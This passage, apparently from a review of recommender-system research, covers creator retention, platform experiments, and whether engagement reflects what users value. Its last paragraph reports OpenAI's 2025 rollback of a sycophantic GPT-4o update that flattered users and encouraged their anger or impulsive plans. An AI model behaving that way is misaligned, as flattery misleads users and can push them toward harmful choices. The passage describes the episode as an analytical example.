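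Their recommender, EcoAgent, has to learn all this by trial and error. Unlike LP-RS, it also gives some weight to creators' own satisfaction in its objective. For each possible recommendation, it estimates how much better off the creator would be if the recommendation were made, and combines this "uplift" with the user's expected future reward.

Zhan and colleagues tested EcoAgent with 50 users and 10 creators over 20 steps. In their main setting, creators' satisfaction levels off as their audience grows, so one more recommendation raises a struggling creator's satisfaction much more than an established one's. EcoAgent then directs users toward struggling creators. With up to 60% of the weight on creators, their satisfaction rose with little harm to users, and at some weights users did better too. With all the weight on creators, users did noticeably worse, though still better than with random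 recommendations.

The result depends heavily on that levelling off. When satisfaction rose in a straight line, a recommendation was worth the same to every creator, and weighting creators made no difference. Zhan and colleagues then made one group of creators respond more strongly to attention than another. EcoAgent favoured the more responsive group, which raised total creator satisfaction but left fewer creators on the platform than an agent that considered only users. Adding creators' satisfaction to the objective therefore doesn't by itself keep creators on the platform. Zhan and colleagues suggest estimating how much a recommendation changes a creator's chance of staying, which is closer to what the 2020 constraint does.

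### When the myopic policy does well

*Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) replaces the sharp threshold with gradual change. Groups of creators grow with more exposure, and groups of viewers grow with more satisfaction. A larger group of creators also serves its viewers better, because the platform has more options from which to pick the best. In the 2020 model a good policy can only prevent losses, but in this one it can make the whole platform grow.

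In a synthetic test with 20 groups on each side, the myopic policy did worse over 200 steps than choosing creators at random. This reverses the 2020 result for random sampling because the models differ. Here, the gains from a larger group level off early, at around 100 creators, so spreading attention widely gives many groups most of their gain, and no visits are wasted by falling short of a threshold. The best policy in this test looks ahead to the populations it will produce, and it achieved higher welfare than the random policy with fewer creators.

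Kiyohara and colleagues also show when the myopic policy is a good choice. If growth improves every group of creators at the same constant rate, or doesn't improve them at all, mixing in random recommendations doesn't help. The proof is exact for one group of viewers and approximate for several. The myopic policy can do badly when some groups would improve more than others. In their example, viewers get 1 from one group of creators and 0.9 from another, but only the second group improves as it grows. The myopic policy sends everyone to the first group. By their formula, sending everyone to the second would eventually yield 2.25 times as much welfare.

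Kiyohara and colleagues then repeated the test with KuaiRec, a nearly complete record of how much of each of 3,326 videos 1,411 people watched on the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. Here the myopic policy beat the random one and came close to the look-ahead policy in total welfare. All the mixtures did quite well, and the one with 60% of the weight on looking ahead did best. They attribute the change to milder effects of growth, which make it less important to spread attention.

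In this test the look-ahead policy had to use noisy data to estimate how populations respond, and it did about as well as it did with the true values. The noise was small, but LP-RS was never tested this way. KuaiRec supplies only the viewers' tastes, again measured by what they watched. The curves that determine how fast groups of creators and viewers grow or shrink are invented, and are the same as in the synthetic test.

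## Live platforms: do creators, users and engagement behave as the model assumes?

In the simulations, researchers wrote the rules for when creators leave and what users then lose. Experiments on live platforms can check such rules against how real people behave. The experiments closest to the 2020 paper don't run LP-RS, but they bear on three of the paper's assumptions: creators need an audience to stay, users lose out when creators leave, and giving users what they value improves a platform's long-run engagement.

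### Do creators respond to exposure?

Similar models share the 2020 paper's rule for when creators leave, according to the survey *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024).

Testing the rule is difficult because creators compete for the same viewers. If a platform promotes half of its creators, the other half lose viewers, which distorts the comparison. Platforms therefore often split both sides, so that viewers in one group see only that group's creators. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the split itself. The researchers, who work at Snapchat's parent company, Snap, ran a two-month experiment on a large short-video platform. The groups had the same recommendation policy and differed only in size. As a result, some creators lost part of the audience for their new and little-seen posts, which the platform calls exploration content.

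Other experiments gave creators more attention:

- Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, analyzed a 2022 experiment on a leading Asian short-video platform, which ranked the videos of randomly chosen creators higher. Their results are for small creators, those with fewer than 1,000 followers, who make up about 99% of creators there.
- Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, tested a system called DualRec on Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users and 10 million creators. DualRec picks 200 suitable viewers for each new video and controls 2% of what people see.
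- Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, report an early example from LinkedIn. Its feed gave extra weight to posts whose creators could expect little feedback.
- Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, ran a three-week test on an unnamed short-video platform, with 3% of users and 3% of creators in each group. Users normally got new videos only from the 1% most relevant to them. The test widened that pool for groups of users who were liking fewer of the videos they saw.

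| Experiment | Change in attention | What creators did |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, smaller cut | 32.1% less view time on exploration content | 2.4% fewer submissions |
| Shen and colleagues, larger cut | 46.3% less view time on exploration content | 3.6% fewer submissions |
| Hu and colleagues | 265.65% more exposure | 5.87% more videos |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | 200 chosen viewers for each new video | 2.9% more creators uploading per day after 21 days |
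| Tu and colleagues | Extra weight for creators expecting little feedback | 5.26% more creators retained from an earlier period |
| Yao and colleagues | Wider pool of new videos for some users | Popular creators active per day: −0.2%, +0.24% and +0.48% in weeks 1, 2 and 3 |

Creators respond to attention, but weakly. If a given percentage change in attention always has the same percentage effect, the Snap figures imply that halving the view time on creators' exploration content lowers submissions by about 4%. The figures from Hu and colleagues imply that doubling exposure raises output by about 3%.

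On average, creators seem to post gradually less as they lose engagement, rather than stopping at a threshold. The two cuts at Snap reduced submissions at nearly the same rate, by 0.075% and 0.078% for each 1% of view time lost. Tu and colleagues used a month of LinkedIn data from 100 million active users to estimate each person's chance of posting in the following week. That chance rises quickly with the first few reactions to the person's earlier posts and then levels off, with no sudden jump. This is only a correlation, but it has the same shape as the satisfaction curve in Zhan and colleagues' main simulation, where helping struggling creators worked well.

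But a smooth average doesn't rule out thresholds. If creators have different thresholds, a larger cut in attention pushes more of them below theirs, so the total falls gradually even though each creator either carries on or quits. To detect this, researchers would need to know whether many creators posted slightly less or a few stopped altogether. Shen and colleagues leave creator retention to a companion study, and their measure of view time received omits creators who submitted nothing. The Kwai test used the number of creators active per day, which also doesn't distinguish creators who left from those who post less often.

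How creators respond to engagement matters for LP-RS. If they need to reach a sharp threshold to stay viable, the platform should concentrate its subsidies. If they respond gradually, a small subsidy leads to a little more content, and the platform has less reason to pick a set of creators and abandon the rest.

These tests may also be too short to detect creators leaving. On Kwai, the number of active creators rose gradually over the 21 days, and Chen, Liu and colleagues say creators usually take a long time to become more active. Yao and colleagues likewise suspect that three weeks was too short for most creators to react. A discouraged creator may take months to quit. The Snap test also reduced the audience only for exploration content, so creators with established posts kept the viewers of those posts.

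### Which creators respond, and to what

Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, found large differences in how users respond to engagement. Their experiment covered 4.9 million Twitter users, some of whom had their posts boosted for two weeks. Over the next two weeks, each extra like, reply or retweet led the average user to spend about 8.4 more seconds on the platform. For the most responsive 1%, the figure was over two minutes. Most users didn't significantly change their behavior. The strongest responders tended to have older accounts and more followers, but to use Twitter less regularly.

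A platform that wants to subsidize creators therefore has to work out which ones will respond, and the evidence conflicts. At LinkedIn, people who visited about once a month were more sensitive to feedback than daily visitors. Among small creators, however, Hu and colleagues found that the more popular ones responded more to a boost. A threshold could explain their result, because a boost doesn't help a creator who stays far below it, but so could the more popular creators' greater experience or skill.

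The kind of engagement matters too, because creators respond to what they can see. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that creators on Kwai can't see how long people watch their videos, but can see likes and comments, so DualRec favours viewers who are likely to react. The 2020 paper's main model counts visits, and its extension to watch time would credit creators with engagement they can't see, at least on Kwai. Choosing viewers who react may also reduce the loss to users from subsidising a creator. Chen, Liu and colleagues report that none of their tests reduced daily users or watch time, though they don't give the figures.

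Creators may also post less without leaving. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, a paper with several co-authors at Meta, model creators who stay but choose how much to make. When matching is very precise, a creator's audience depends almost entirely on how relevant she is, so she gains little by making more. The paper proves that, when all users have the same tastes, more precise matching lowers total output beyond a certain point. Simulations with varied tastes show the same trade-off between precision and output. The paper offers little evidence from live platforms. It reports that creators on Instagram post more when they get more traffic, and that sending traffic to popular creators often discourages the others, but the details are covered by a confidentiality agreement.

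Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, used two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok to estimate the effect of attention on how much people post. In one estimate, three more comments lead a Reddit user to post 15% more. The political scientist Kevin Munger quotes this figure in *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*. He accepts that attention leads people to post more, but considers the exact number nearly meaningless because it could change at any time. The same doubt applies to any threshold that a platform estimates from past behavior.

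The threshold is also unlikely to be a living wage for most creators. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, studied earnings on Patreon, where fans pay creators directly. Among creators earning more than $10 a month, the median was between $46 and $72 a month, depending on the social platform they used. Most creators have other sources of income, and the study has no data on who quit. But when earnings are this low, many creators presumably continue for reasons other than money, which makes their thresholds harder for a platform to infer.

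### Do users lose when content disappears?

In the Snap experiment, viewers also engaged less with exploration content when it came from fewer creators. One group, with 10% of viewers, got exploration content from 70% of creators, while another group of the same size got it from only 10% of creators. The second group spent 12.3% less time on exploration content and watched 19% fewer of its stories to the end. They made up for some of this by spending 0.4% more time on established content.

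Shen and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure the effect on all viewing. It hid a random 10% of the whole catalogue from each viewer. The hidden items differed from viewer to viewer, so creators kept most of their potential audience. Total view time fell by 1.18% (95% interval 0.47% to 1.89%). Hiding 5% had no detectable effect.

Shen and colleagues explain the small loss by assuming that engagement depends on the best match available. When there are many candidates, the next best is usually almost as good. In their model, keeping a fraction p of the catalogue lowers engagement by

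1 − p^(1/α)

where a larger α means that losing candidates matters less. The first experiment kept one seventh of the creators in the comparison group, and its 12.3% loss gives an α of about 15 for view time. With that value, the formula predicts a loss of 0.7% when p is 0.9, which is within the range that the second experiment found. The range is wide, however, so this is a fairly weak test of the formula.

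Random removal may greatly understate what users lose when a niche creator leaves. It removes about a tenth of every niche, whereas a niche creator's departure can remove nearly everything that a small group likes. That loss would barely change an average over all viewers. In the example from De Pasquale and colleagues, losing creator 2 lowers total relevance by less than 4%, from 189 to 182, but the ten users who liked her best lose more than three quarters of theirs.

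Where suitable content is scarce, Shen and colleagues expect losses to grow faster than their formula predicts. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, view time on exploration content fell by 29.8%, compared with a predicted 21.3%.

Random removal may overstate the loss for the average user, though, because it also hides popular videos whose creators are in no danger of leaving. Hu and colleagues report an experiment that avoids this problem, in which the Asian platform hid half of small creators' videos from some viewers. Those viewers' average watch time rose by 0.33%. It rose among less active viewers but fell among active ones, who Hu and colleagues say care more about variety.

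This result counts against guaranteeing every small creator an audience, but not against the 2020 paper's selective subsidies. The experiment didn't single out niche creators with loyal users, who are the paper's main focus. The small creators could also still reach everyone outside the test group, so we can't learn much from the result about what would happen if they stopped making videos.

The model may also be wrong about the creators who remain. In the 2020 model, they receive the visits of any creator who leaves. But Hu and colleagues cite two studies of what happened after a star left. Qian and Xie found that when a star left the streaming site Twitch, viewing fell and other creators made less effort for several months. Foerderer and colleagues found that other creators' output fell by 17% to 20%, mainly because they posted less and not because they quit. These findings show that the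 remaining creators may not simply absorb the audience. However, stars are the creators least likely to fall below the model's threshold, so the findings don't show what happens when a small creator leaves.

### Recommending people so that they stay

Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job site, provides the nearest live counterpart to the comparison between LP-RS and the myopic policy. It recommends candidates to recruiters, who can then send them scouting messages. The candidates correspond to creators, since they may leave if nobody shows interest. The site used to rank them by the probability of a match. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tested a ranking that raises candidates who have recently received fewer than three messages, as long as a match is reasonably likely. The boost shrinks as a candidate appears near the top of more recruiters' lists.

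The test ran for four weeks in late 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The main analysis compared 20,900 candidates shown to recruiters using the old ranking with 20,400 shown to recruiters using the new one. The odds of leaving were 4.3% lower with the new ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). Many candidates appeared in both groups, which makes the comparison less clear. Among the roughly 12,600 who appeared in only one group, the odds were 5.2% lower with the new ranking, which was also not significant (p = 0.223).

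Ute and colleagues found no sign that the new ranking drove companies away. There were 5.4% more matches, though this too could be chance. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the ranking helps candidates with little harm to recruiters.

The experiment doesn't establish that a threshold exists either. Candidates with very few matches were much more likely to leave, and further matches made little difference to those who already had several. But Ute and colleagues chose the cut-off of three messages from a model that predicts who will leave, without formally testing whether the risk changes sharply there. They also note that the relationship may not be causal. Losing interest in finding a job may cause someone both to get fewer messages and to leave.

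### Does engagement track what users value?

Most of these experiments measure the benefit to users by view time, likes or completed videos. The usual reason, given by Mummalaneni and colleagues, is that platforms typically can't measure utility directly, so they use engagement instead. The 2020 paper's tests on real data also use engagement in place of utility. To check whether engagement reflects utility, researchers have to ask users.

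For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed about 800 Twitter users posts from their own engagement-ranked feeds in early 2023, along with the latest posts from accounts the users followed. For each post, they asked whether the user wanted to see posts like it. Overall, users slightly preferred the posts the algorithm had chosen. But they did not prefer its political posts, which were more often angry and hostile to the other side, and which made users feel worse about their political opponents.

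Milli and colleagues also reranked the posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility but may have reinforced echo chambers, so stated preferences aren't a perfect guide to welfare either.

The audit shows that engagement can be a poor measure of user utility for some kinds of content. If a platform used predicted engagement as the reward in LP-RS, it could subsidize creators whose posts users would rather not see. However, the 2020 paper's assumption is about long-run engagement, and a survey at one point in time can't show whether a platform eventually loses people by showing them posts they dislike.

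Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. The campaign instead raised late-night engagement by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo argues that the campaign made the platform show content that turned out to be in high demand, and that the algorithm learned from the response and changed what it recommended afterwards. The engagement figures measure use, not what viewers wanted, so it is unclear from them whether anyone regretted the extra time. But the experiment shows that a platform's estimate of people's tastes depends on what it has already shown them, whereas the 2020 model assumes that the platform knows those tastes from the start.

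Chatbots can have a similar problem with short-term feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, within days of releasing it. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger or impulsive plans. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in small-scale trials had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The episode bears only on the paper's assumption about engagement and utility,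 because it concerns the choice of objective and not creators leaving.
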